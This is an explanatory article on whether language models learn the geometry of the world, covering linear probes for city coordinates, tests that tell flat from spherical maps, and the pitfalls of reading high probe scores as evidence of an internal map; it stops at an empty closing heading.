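# Whether language and vision models learn the geometry of the world from training data

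## What would it mean for a network to learn the shape of the world?

Neural networks trained on text, images or synthetic records often develop internal structure that corresponds to the layout of the places their data describe. When a large language model processes the word "Paris", a simple calculation on the model's internal numbers gives an estimate of the city's latitude and longitude, although nobody gave the model a map. Researchers disagree about how much this shows the network has learned. A network could hold only rough positions, or it could hold a map with correct distances and use it to produce its answers. The map could be flat or spherical. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about, because the key terms had no fixed meaning.

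### From text to points in space

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next would get a slightly higher probability. The training procedure repeats these steps over an enormous amount of text and has no component specific to geography.

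Each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that token. (Researchers also use "embedding" for the vector that represents a place or some other item inside a network.) In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the residual stream is a vector that starts as the embedding and that each layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one piece of input. Gurnee and Tegmark, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), ran place names through Llama-2 models and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, which gave them one activation per place at every layer.

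A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, so the activations for Paris, Rome and Tokyo have distances and directions between them. Nobody can draw a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers usually plot principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which a set of points varies most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A plot of the first two keeps the largest differences between points, so it will not show geography if geography accounts for only a small part of the variation.

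A network can form a map because text about places contains information about where they are. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire explains the idea with the months of the year. Neighbouring months, such as December and January, tend to appear in similar contexts, and a model that captures these regularities ends up with the months in a ring. For place names, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear close together in text, depends mainly on how far apart the places are.

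A map is also a compact way to store distances. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on records such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", in which random codes stand for 5,075 real cities. The networks never received coordinates. A network that memorised the distance between every pair of cities would have to store about 12.9 million numbers. Two coordinates per city come to about 10,000 numbers, and every distance can be calculated from them. A network of limited size would therefore benefit from learning a map, provided that training can find one.

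### Four claims about a map

Talk of a network "learning geography" can mean any of four things:

- Positions are decodable. A probe, which is a simple formula fitted to activations, recovers where things are.
- Internal distances match. Things near or far in the world are near or far inside the network.
- The network uses the map. An intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations, alters the output in the way the map predicts.
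- The network states the shape. Its output correctly describes the world as round, or as flat.

Even if we can decode every city's position from a network, the distances between cities inside the network may not match the real ones. For example, a network might store a latitude, a longitude and a population number for each city, with the population number ranging a thousand times more widely than the other two. A formula that ignores the population number would recover every position exactly, but inside the network Tokyo would be close to Delhi and far from the small towns around Tokyo. Park's networks are close to a real example of this. The one trained only on distance questions arranged its cities in thread-like strands, while one trained on angles arranged them in a two-dimensional sheet. Park could decode coordinates from both with an R² near 1, which means the predictions accounted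 for nearly all the variation in the coordinates. Park concludes that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

A network may contain a map with perfect distances and never use it. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activation has two blocks and whose later layers read only one of them. The unread block could contain a perfect map of the globe, and erasing it would not change any of the network's answers. This is plausible because a map can come from the data itself. Even without a network, a weighted sum can extract a rough model of geography from tables of word co-occurrence. Gurnee and Tegmark likewise caution that decoding something well with their probes does not imply that the model uses it.

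A network can use a shape without describing it. Goodfire trained a network to predict the next frame of a simple video of a car rolling in a valley. The network's activations for different car positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along this curve, the car in the predicted frame moved smoothly up and down the hill. So the car's position can be decoded from the activations, and the network uses it. But the network outputs only pictures, and no picture is a statement that the valley is curved. Park's city networks can't describe shape either, because their records contain no word for "flat" or "round".

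The reverse failure, stating the world's shape correctly without having learned it, is the most familiar one. A model trained only on copies of the sentence "The Earth is round" would complete that sentence correctly without representing where any city is. Asking a chatbot about the shape of the Earth mostly tests whether it can repeat what people have written.

Li and colleagues put several of these distinctions into a formal definition. Let W be the world and X the data, which some process of observation, α, produces from the world. For a language model, α covers everything that goes into people writing about places. The network's early layers turn data into activations Z by a function f₁, and its later layers turn activations into outputs Y by a function f₂. Now take a simplified picture of the world, M, for example a list of latitudes and longitudes, together with a function φ that assigns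 to each state of the world its picture. The activations contain a world model if there is a readout g from Z to M with

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every state w of the world, at least approximately. Both g and φ have to be simple, and g is often a weighted sum. Without that restriction the definition would be empty, because a complicated enough g could manufacture a map out of almost anything.

Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model is learned only if no equally simple readout can get M directly from the raw data. It is emergent only if no simple readout can get M from the output, which excludes networks whose task is to print coordinates. It is causal if some aspect of the output depends on the activations in a way that M alone can predict. Li and colleagues think more work would be needed before Gurnee and Tegmark's maps count as learned. Many people reserve the term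 "world model" for structure that meets the causal condition, meaning that it corresponds to the world and the network uses it.

### Telling flat from round by distances alone

The distances between points on a map are enough to determine its shape. In *Proof that the world is not flat*, Physics Forums user Whitehole quotes a textbook by the physicist A. Zee that demonstrates this with an airline's table of distances. Paris, Berlin and Barcelona can be drawn on a sheet of paper as a triangle with the right proportions. Rome cannot then be added, because no spot on the paper is the right distance from all three.

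The effect is easier to see with places further apart, such as the North Pole, N, and four places on the equator, A, B, C and D, spaced 90 degrees of longitude apart. On the globe, each equatorial place is about 10,000 km from the pole and from each of its two neighbours, and about 20,000 km from the place opposite.

No flat drawing can have all these distances right. A and C are 20,000 km apart, and the pole is 10,000 km from each, so going from A to C by way of the pole is no longer than going straight. On a flat sheet any detour adds length, so the pole would have to be at the midpoint of the line from A to C. B and D are also 10,000 km from both A and C, so they would have to be at that same midpoint. But on the globe, B is 10,000 km from the pole and 20,000 km from D.

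The argument fails on the globe, as it should, because the many shortest routes from A to C have different midpoints. One route goes over the pole, one through B, one through D, and others in between.

Every flat map distorts some distances, and different maps distort different ones. A disc centred on the pole shows the correct distances from the pole and between opposite points, but it puts neighbouring points about 14,100 km apart (10,000 times the square root of 2). A flat chart, which places points by latitude and longitude, distorts distances across its seam, the line where the map is cut. If the chart runs from 180° west to 180° east, with A at 0°, B at 90° east, C at the right-hand edge and D at 90° west, then C and D are neighbours on the Earth but 30,000 km apart on the chart.

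| Pair of places | Along the globe's surface | Disc centred on the pole | Latitude–longitude chart | Straight line through the globe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole and equatorial place | 10,000 km | 10,000 km | 10,000 km (the pole fills the whole top edge) | 9,000 km |
| Neighbours on the equator | 10,000 km | 14,100 km | 10,000 km, but 30,000 km across the seam | 9,000 km |
| Opposite places on the equator | 20,000 km | 20,000 km | 20,000 km | 12,700 km |

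The last column matters for neural networks because the midpoint argument works in flat space of any dimension, including the space of activations. Straight-line distances between activations therefore can't match great-circle distances, the shortest distances along the Earth's surface, for all five places. This is true even if the places lie on a perfect sphere in three of the network's many dimensions. If R is the Earth's radius and d the great-circle distance, the straight line through the globe has length 2R sin(d/2R), which falls further below d as d grows. Nearer places are still nearer, but anyone who tests for matching distances has to specify whether they are measured through the sphere or along its surface, or a perfect globe will seem to fail.

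*Six mathematical gems from the history of Distance Geometry* (Liberti and Lavor, 2015) recounts the history of the general theory behind such tests. The Cayley-Menger determinant of four points is computed from the squares of the six distances between them, and it is proportional to the squared volume of the tetrahedron with those points as corners. If the points lie in a plane, the volume is zero and so is the determinant. For N, A, B and C the determinant is negative, which is impossible for four points in ordinary space because a squared volume can't be negative.

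A world that fails the flat test is not necessarily round. Liberti and Lavor include a result of Kurt Gödel's from the early 1930s: if the six distances between four points fit the corners of a solid in ordinary space, the points also fit on some sphere, with the same distances measured along its surface. Finding a sphere that fits four such points is therefore no evidence that the world is round, but a fifth place can provide a test. N, A, B and C fix the size of the sphere. D is 10,000 km from N, A and C, so on that sphere it must be either at B or directly opposite B. If D is a different place from B, it should be 20,000 km from B, and it is. On a world of some other shape, that prediction could have failed.

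### Local and global evidence

Zee's four European cities and the four places N, A, B and C can be tested in the same way, by drawing each set on flat paper from five of its six distances and comparing the sixth with the real one. For Barcelona, Berlin, Paris and Rome, using distances that participants in the forum thread looked up, the drawing puts Paris and Rome 1,106 km apart. The real distance is about 1,109 km, and an error of a mile or so in the table could hide the difference. The mismatch is much larger for N, A, B and C, where A and C are at most 17,300 km apart on paper but 20,000 km apart on the globe.

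A circle shows how the margin shrinks. On a plane, the circumference of a circle of radius r is 2πr. On a sphere, with r measured along the surface, it is

2πR sin(r/R) ≈ 2πr (1 − r²/6R²).

With R = 6,371 km and r = 100 km, the correction r²/6R² is about 0.00004. The circle's circumference is 628 km, and it differs by about 26 metres between the plane and the sphere. People who write about journeys of that length round to the nearest kilometre at best. At a radius of 2,000 km, which takes in most of the contiguous United States, the difference is still only 1.6 percent. At 10,000 km, the circle around the pole is the equator, which is 40,000 km long but would be 62,800 km long on a flat world.

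Data about short distances therefore cannot determine the shape in practice, and in some cases they cannot do so even in principle. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube, for example, changes no distance within a small patch. Someone confined to that patch could measure with unlimited precision and never find out that the surface joins up with itself. Detecting this requires global evidence, from relations that span a large part of the surface.

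Strassler (2022), in *Geometry From Within*, uses the January 2022 volcanic eruption in Tonga to illustrate how "geometry can be learned from the inside," using only measurements made on the ground. The eruption's shock wave went round the Earth several times, and weather stations recorded each pass. On a sphere, a wave takes the same time to return whichever direction it sets out in, so stations in China and the Netherlands, which lie in quite different directions from Tonga, should record the same interval between passes. On a lopsided world the intervals would differ, and if the world had an edge, the edge would reflect the wave.

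A network trained on text is in a comparable position, except that it cannot choose its measurements. Most of what people write about places concerns the next town or the neighbouring country, and nearly all of that is compatible with a flat world. Sentences that bear on the world's shape, such as those about flights over the Arctic or voyages across the Pacific, are rarer. Anyone examining the network has the same problem with local evidence. An accurate map of American states inside a model is good evidence that positions can be decoded from it, but almost no evidence about whether the model's world is round.

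### The inner shape need not copy the outer one

Suppose a researcher did find a flat chart inside a network, complete with a seam in the Pacific. It would not follow that the network treats the Earth as flat. Later layers could take the stored latitudes φ and longitudes λ and apply the standard formula for a sphere:

cos(d/R) = sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos(λ₁ − λ₂).

For C and D, the two neighbours on either side of the seam, both latitudes are zero and the longitudes differ by 270 degrees. The cosine of 270 degrees is zero, so d is a quarter of the way round the Earth, or 10,000 km, which is correct. A network with this arrangement would pass every test of its answers even though its internal distances were wrong by a factor of three. A network could equally represent its cities on a globe and still give their correct positions on a flat wall map.

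Park considered giving the invented world a spherical surface, and early experiments used one. The final version is flat, partly because a weighted sum can read off flat coordinates cleanly. Park's more basic reason is that neither a plane nor a sphere is the natural choice. Whatever the world's shape, a network starts from random positions and has to build its own arrangement, which it can then transform nonlinearly.

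Curvature inside a network is an equally poor guide when taken by itself. Karkada and colleagues find that language models hold historical years on a bent curve, although a timeline is straight, and geographic maps on "curved sheets". Their model of how this happens for the American states uses ordinary flat distances between map coordinates, so the bend does not come from the roundness of the Earth. It comes from the way co-occurrence falls off with distance. (The curvature in Grover, Zeng and colleagues' *Text Has Curvature* (2026) is something else again, a measure of how the words before and after a gap combine to narrow down what belongs in it.)

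The best map a probe can find may also be much less accurate than the network's answers. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for the positions of stars and constellations inside seven open models. At the best layers, probes recovered positions from six of the models with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees, wider than many constellations. The probe error was far larger for the seventh, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but when asked directly for coordinates, that model placed over 70 percent of the objects to within one degree.

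## How do researchers read a map out of a language model?

Researchers can look for a map in a language model by fitting a probe to its activations or by questioning it and plotting its answers. Most published work uses probes, and the first results were modest.

### Early probes found only rough positions

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, took 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants and put each name into simple sentences such as "She moved to X". They ran the sentences through BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, transformers from 2018 and 2019, and recorded the activations for the city's name. For comparison, they used Word2Vec, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. They then fitted a linear probe to 80 percent of the cities and used it to predict the latitude and longitude of the rest.

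The average error was 3,077 km for the larger version of BERT, 4,498 km for GPT-2 and 3,447 km for Word2Vec. As a baseline, Liétard and colleagues shuffled the coordinates among the cities and fitted the probes again. These probes couldn't learn any geography, and their average error was about 7,000 km. The probes trained on the correct coordinates had therefore cut the error by roughly a third to a half, which was usually enough to find the right continent but little more. They concluded that language models encode limited geographic information, although the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones.

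The results were much better for a more local question, whether two countries share a border. A probe answered it from the activations for the two countries with 81 to 87 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent with shuffled answers. Testing only borders would not have revealed how poor the positions were.

### Fitting a probe to Llama-2

Two years later, Gurnee and Tegmark repeated the exercise with far larger models and ten times as many places. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* covers Meta's Llama-2 models, released in 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The largest model in the 2021 study had about 345 million. The world dataset contains cities, lakes, buildings and other places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. Two other datasets cover the contiguous United States and New York City.

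The researchers used the activation at the last token of each name because a Llama model reads from left to right and has seen the whole name only at that point. In the 7-billion model this activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, and in the 70-billion model a list of 8,192. They stacked the activations into a matrix A with one row per place, and the true latitudes and longitudes into a matrix Y with two columns. The probe is a matrix of weights W, chosen so that AW comes close to Y:

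Ŵ = arg min ( ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² ) = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term in the brackets adds up the squared errors, in degrees. The second term is the ridge penalty, which gives ridge regression its name. It grows with the size of the weights, which keeps the probe from relying heavily on tiny accidental differences between activations. The number λ sets the penalty's strength. Gurnee and Tegmark chose it by leaving out each training place in turn and predicting its location from the others. The expression on the right, where I is the identity matrix, is the exact solution, so fitting the probe takes a single calculation.

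Researchers predict the position of a new place by multiplying its activation by Ŵ. All the published scores are for places not used to fit Ŵ. The table gives R² averaged over latitude and longitude at a layer 60 percent of the way through each model.

| Dataset | Places | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion | 70 billion, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
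| United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. They also rose with model size. Adding a question about the place's location before its name made almost no difference, but adding ten random tokens there lowered the score noticeably.

The nonlinear probe in the last column is a small neural network with 256 hidden units, which can fit many relationships that a weighted sum cannot. It hardly improved on the linear probe, and Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the coordinates are stored in a linear form. (Karkada and colleagues offer an explanation from word statistics for why weighted sums do so well, and the post *There is a globe in your LLM* reports probes of the same kind for three coordinates instead of two.)

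Later work makes the jump from "limited" geography in 2021 to a recognisable world map in 2023 look less abrupt. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, fitted the same kind of probe to a wide range of smaller models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Even tiny models gave a rough map, and accuracy increased consistently with size. The errors were largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and they were spread more unequally across countries in larger models. Places tended to have smaller errors if their country's name appeared often in the training text, while their population made no difference.

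### How a good score can mislead

A linear probe with as many weights per coordinate as there are training places can usually fit any coordinates, even shuffled ones. Liétard and colleagues also probed for the positions of countries, with about 200 countries to train on and at least 768 numbers per country from each transformer. Without a penalty on the weights, a perfect fit to the training countries would not have been evidence of a map. Testing the probe on places it wasn't trained on reveals this problem, and training on shuffled coordinates shows how large the error is when a probe has learned nothing. The risk is lower for Llama-2, which had four to eight training places for every number in the activation.

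Another safeguard is to give the probe fewer numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark reduced each activation to its largest principal components before fitting. With a few components, the probe put places in roughly the right order from south to north and from west to east, but it needed many more to predict the actual degrees accurately. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) cut the activations of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to 300 components, and R² fell only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and to 0.87 for longitude.

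This is a better check than the one Godey and colleagues used to show that larger models don't score higher merely because their activations are longer. They joined each activation to a copy of itself, doubling its length, and found slightly lower scores. But a copy gives the probe no new directions. For ridge regression, doubling each activation is mathematically the same as halving λ, so the test was very unlikely to give a different result.

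Neighbours cause a subtler problem. A random split might put Lyon in the training set and Grenoble in the test set. A probe that had picked up only a signal for "in France" would put Grenoble near the middle of France, which isn't far off. If the model has a separate signal m for each country, equal to 1 for places in that country and 0 otherwise, the probe can build a latitude out of them:

latitude ≈ 46 × m(France) + 36 × m(Japan) − 25 × m(Australia) + …

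In this case the model represents which country each place is in, and the probe supplies the geography, because the researchers gave it the coordinates. Barenholtz calculated that predicting every place at the average position of its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any score in the table. A probe could therefore get a high R² on the world dataset even if the model has no map.

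Gurnee and Tegmark recognised this danger and fitted further probes, leaving out one whole country each time. They measured proximity error, the share of all places whose predicted positions fall nearer to a place's true position than its own prediction does. Guessing gives 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.07 with an ordinary train-test split and 0.16 when the probe had not been trained on the place's country. The probes generally put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. For missing boroughs of New York, the error was 0.43, barely better than guessing. Gurnee and Tegmark called the results weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe must convert into degrees.

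When a country is left out of the training set, though, its neighbours are still there, so a probe can place France fairly well by its resemblance to Spain, Belgium and Germany. Barenholtz left out whole continents, one at a time. R² for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than always guessing the average position. When the Americas were missing, the typical error in longitude was about 150 degrees. Longitude is a somewhat unfair test here, since a probe that has never seen a place in the western half of the map has to extrapolate. Latitude is a fairer test because most European latitudes also occur in North America or Asia, yet with Europe missing the typical error in latitude was still 34 degrees. If one direction in the activations meant "further north" everywhere, a probe fitted on four continents should have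 worked on the fifth.

Llama-2 does carry some information about position beyond country membership. Barenholtz subtracted from the activations everything that the country label could predict, which reduced the R² of a new probe to 0.01 or less. The new probe could still order places within their countries, with a correlation of about 0.55 between true and predicted latitude. This information resembles a set of blurred national maps, and there is no proof yet that they share the same pair of axes. Barenholtz tested no model larger than the 7-billion-parameter one, so larger models may do better across continents.

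Some of a probe's success may also come from the input. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about the words it receives, so researchers often fit the same probe to an untrained copy and count only the improvement over it. For place names, this information is mainly spelling. Names ending in "-shire" are mostly in England, and many of Gurnee and Tegmark's entries had forms such as "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well spelling alone predicts location, using counts of the two- to four-letter sequences in each name and no language model. The R² was 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York. Llama-2 scores well above this for the world and the United States. For New York, the 7-billion-parameter model scores below it and the 70-billion-parameter model is within its margin of error. Gurnee and Tegmark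 suggested that sufficiently large models might eventually form detailed maps of single cities, but their New York scores are not evidence of such a map, because borough names and street numbers explain them equally well.

Trained word vectors are a harder standard to beat. Barenholtz represented each place by the average of the fixed vectors for the words in its name and got an R² between 0.50 and 0.59 on the world dataset. This supports Liétard and colleagues' finding that Word2Vec already contained a good deal of geography. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which avoid ambiguity about which place a name refers to, reached 0.79. On the same places, Llama-2 scored about 0.9, and its typical error was 758 km instead of 2,448 km. The transformer's processing improves on fixed vectors, but mostly by putting more places in the right country.

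Finally, a model may never use the information that a probe finds. Gurnee and Tegmark addressed this by searching Llama-2 for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found several whose output tracked latitude or longitude fairly well on its own. The coordinates helped determine which neurons were chosen, but the neurons' weights came entirely from next-token prediction.

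They then set single neurons in the 7-billion model to zero and looked for the Wikipedia passages where its predictions worsened most. For one neuron, most of these passages were about climate, and the next token was often the code for a type of tropical climate. For another, they included a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in "Europe". The increase in loss there means that the model gave "Europe" about a seventh of its previous probability. So the neuron affects the output, but a neuron for "Europe" is as consistent with the model having learned regional labels as with it having learned a map. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, altered spatial representations more directly in two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and report that this changed how well the models predicted words.

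### Looking for spatial patterns without a probe

A latitude probe looks only for numbers that rise steadily from south to north. It would miss an activation that was high in every large city, or high in one region and low everywhere else. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, used a statistic from geography that makes no assumption about the shape of the pattern. It measures spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. The standard measure is Moran's I:

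I = (n / Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ) × Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of places, xᵢ is the value at place i, x̄ is the average over all places, and wᵢⱼ is how strongly places i and j count as neighbours (in the simplest version, 1 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs). If neighbours tend to have values on the same side of the average, the products in the numerator are mostly positive and I is well above zero. If the values are scattered at random, I is close to zero.

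De Sabbata and colleagues fed about 20,000 place names from the United Kingdom, Italy and four north-eastern American states to Mistral-7B, a model about the same size as the smallest Llama-2. They calculated Moran's I for each of 4,096 numbers from each of three layers, and about 15 percent had a statistically significant I of at least 0.3. Some of this spatial clustering comes from the set-up. To distinguish places with the same name, the researchers added the Italian province, the American state or the country within the United Kingdom to each name, then averaged the activations over all the tokens. Two villages in the same province therefore shared part of their input, which makes their activations similar whatever the model has learned. Patterns larger than a province are more informative. One number rose gradually from the north of Italy to the south, although no prompt mentioned northern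 or southern Italy.

Many of these numbers responded to several unrelated areas. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than neurons, so each neuron takes part in representing several. Researchers try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce activations from a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. For an activation a, the features are f = TopK(ReLU(Ea + b)) and the reconstruction is Df. E, b and D are learned, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest entries. Because only some features can be active at once, training favors features that each represent something that occurs as a unit.

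The autoencoder in this study turned the 4,096 numbers of a middle layer into 32,768 features. One was high across southern Italy and low elsewhere. Another was high in large cities, including London, Milan and New York. A third responded to both north-eastern Italy and north-western England, so the autoencoder had not fully separated the two regions. Only 67 features, or 0.2 percent, showed a clear spatial pattern, and De Sabbata and colleagues suggest that the model's geographic information is sparse and diffuse. But more than 99.5 percent of the features were zero for every place name, so only about 150 were ever active, and the 67 make up more than 40 percent of those. The autoencoder had more features than there were place names to train on, so the low percentage may reflect the autoencoder's size more than anything about Mistral.

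### Asking about one coordinate at a time

A poor probe score doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, as the star positions in gpt-oss-120b showed. The alternative is to ask the model directly, which needs no access to activations. A blogger who signs as henry described such a test in *how does a blind model see the earth*, published in August 2025. The model gets coordinates from across the globe, one pair at a time, and is instructed to reply only "Land" or "Water". Each question is a fresh conversation, so the model never sees its earlier answers. With a point every two degrees, a map takes about 16,000 questions.

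Where the software reveals the probabilities of the possible next tokens, the brightness of each point is

P(Land) / (P(Land) + P(Water)).

For other models, henry asked the same question four times and used the share of "Land" answers (Willison, 2025).

The maps improved steadily with model size. The smallest of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with half a billion parameters, answered that everything is land. The 7-billion-parameter model produced smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are, and larger versions separated Africa and South America. The best models produced recognisable coastlines. But a version of one Qwen model that Alibaba had trained further for programming drew a much worse map than the ordinary version. The test measures how well a model can express geography when asked about coordinates. Further training can damage that ability even if the underlying knowledge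 survives, and a person who could sketch the continents from memory might also do badly on the test.

Memorised coordinates alone do not seem to explain these maps. The models' training text does contain long lists of places with their coordinates, from Wikipedia and public databases, but these lists mostly name towns and landmarks. Few of the points on a regular grid would be on them, especially in the open ocean. A model that could only recall entries would have no basis for an answer anywhere else, so its map would show specks of land around well-known places. The smaller models' maps instead showed broad, smooth continents with no detail.

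A model might well produce such pictures by memorising a list of points and giving each new point the same answer as the nearest entry. Even then, it must be able to tell which coordinates are near each other, and a set of known points with a way of filling the gaps between them is already a simple map. It is harder to tell whether a model is generalising when its map is very sharp, because a very large model could have memorised detailed coastline data. Smooth blobs on a grid of latitude and longitude also don't show that a model has any notion of distance on the Earth's surface, since filling gaps by comparing the coordinate numbers would look the same.

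More formal tests don't always separate recall from generalisation either. *GPSBench* (2026), a benchmark on GPS coordinates for text-only models, takes its places from GeoNames, a public database of the kind a model could have memorised. It leaves out seas, deserts and the polar regions, where a memorised list would help least.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested this by training three recent open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. They used text from Airbnb listings and withheld whole areas of each city from training. Some versions of the models received coordinates as text, while others received a numerical code designed to reflect how places are laid out in space. The versions given text best described the locations they had trained on, but those given the code did better in the withheld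 areas. This partly supports the objection at the scale of city streets. Two nearby addresses can have coordinates that differ in several tokens, so a model that reads them as text can memorize each address more easily than it can infer what lies between them.

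## Is the map inside language models flat or round?

Gurnee and Tegmark's world map is flat because they fitted their probes to two numbers, latitude and longitude. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, a post from October 2024, Jacob Drori fitted probes to three numbers instead. If φ is latitude and λ is longitude, a place on a globe of radius 1 has the coordinates

x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ.

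Drori used Gurnee and Tegmark's landmarks and took activations from 70 percent of the way through the layers of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The test set was a random fifth of the landmarks, none of which were used to fit the probe. On average, the predicted positions were 535 miles (about 860 km) from the true ones, measured in a straight line through the Earth. The predictions form a recognisable globe when plotted in three dimensions.

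### Why a globe-shaped plot is weak evidence

The shape of the plot depends partly on the probe. Ridge regression fits each coordinate separately, so a researcher can choose three coordinates instead of two without changing the activations. Drori also successfully fitted a flat map to the same model.

Both fits can succeed if the activations contain enough smooth functions of position. Suppose some activations are high around the Mediterranean and fade with distance, others do the same around the Great Lakes, and so on for many regions. Weighted sums of these activations can approximate latitude and longitude, and they can approximate x, y and z equally well. They could probably also approximate the coordinates of a heart-shaped map projection, so a successful fit is not enough to show that the model represents the Earth in a particular shape.

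Drori's result rules out the possibility that the activations hold position only as a latitude number and a longitude number, because no weighted sum of the two could produce x, which is highest near the Greenwich meridian and falls off in both directions. But an activation in this model has 4,096 numbers, so it has room for much more than those two. A high score for longitude is equally weak evidence of a flat map. Longitude jumps by 360 degrees at the seam, and smooth functions can't reproduce a jump, but so few landmarks lie near the seam that a probe can fail there and still have a high R².

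The choice of landmarks also made the task easier. As with Llama-2, the random split meant that most test landmarks were close to landmarks in the training set. Drori had also removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks because the model couldn't identify their country. The model could therefore identify the country of every remaining landmark, and Barenholtz's calculation showed that this is enough for a high R². A probe that picked up only the country would still produce a globe, with each country's landmarks placed at its centre.

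### Where a flat chart and a globe disagree

Flat and round maps differ most clearly at the 180-degree meridian. Suva in Fiji and Apia in Samoa are about 1,150 km apart, but the meridian runs between them, so a flat map puts them at opposite edges. If a model's map were flat, its activations for these two cities should be much further apart than for two cities separated by 1,150 km elsewhere. The activations might be close for other reasons, since both cities are capitals of Pacific island states and appear in similar texts, so a fair test needs comparison pairs that are just as alike in other respects.

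All lines of longitude meet at the poles. Longyearbyen in Svalbard and Utqiagvik in Alaska are about 3,400 km apart across the Arctic, even though they are almost half the map's width apart on a flat world map.

Long distances also help distinguish a flat map from a round one. Going halfway round the equator instead of a quarter of the way doubles the distance on a flat chart, but multiplies the length of the straight line through a globe by only 1.4. But distances that level off inside a network don't prove there is a globe. They would also level off if the similarity between places faded with distance, because two places that have nothing in common can't become any less similar.

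Finally, the share of the variation in the activations that the map explains also matters. If globe coordinates appear among the largest principal components, the probe is less likely to have assembled them from many minor features. The relative variances of the coordinates also help distinguish a globe from a flat map. For places spread evenly over the Earth, the three globe coordinates have equal variance, whereas on a flat map of latitude and longitude, the variance of longitude is about seven times that of latitude.

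*Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (2026) applies seam and pole tests to location encoders, which are networks that turn a pair of coordinates into a vector. The seam test measures how far the output jumps between two points on either side of the 180° meridian. The pole test compares the outputs for the same pole when it is given different longitudes. The outputs of two of the encoders, SINR and SatCLIP, are continuous across the seam. Such tests are harder to run on a language model because its usual input is a place name, and few well-known places are near the seam or the poles.

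### Ordering cities across the Pacific

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, tried a seam test on text embeddings, the vectors that some language models produce to summarise a whole text. They used Google's text-embedding-004 and entered well-known places in the form "Manhattan, United States". They divided the places into three stretches: Manhattan east to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo, and Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. For each stretch, they subtracted the vectors for places at one end from those for places at the other to get a direction, then ranked the places along it.

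Kendall's τ measures how closely each ranking matches the true order. It is 1 if every pair of places is in the right order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and about 0 for a random order. The stretch that crosses the seam, from Tokyo to Manhattan, had the highest τ at 0.85, compared with 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest and 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo.

This result is stronger evidence than it may seem. Suppose the embeddings held longitude as a single number with its seam at 180 degrees. Tokyo is at about +140 and Manhattan at about −74, so the direction from Tokyo to Manhattan would point towards lower numbers. The ranking would correctly put every place on the Asian side before every place on the American side, but within each side it would be backwards, with New York before Los Angeles. If a fraction p of the places are on the Asian side, then

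τ = 2p(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² = −(1 − 2p)²,

which is never above zero. A value of 0.85 is incompatible with that kind of chart.

The embeddings don't necessarily contain a closed loop. Each of the three stretches has its own direction, and nobody has yet shown that they join into one ring. A strip bent into a horseshoe, with a gap in the Pacific, would also put the places on both sides of the gap in the right order. Feuerstein and colleagues say only that the model may be capturing a circular representation, and they plan to test this with a circular projection.

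### Fitting several shapes to the same cities

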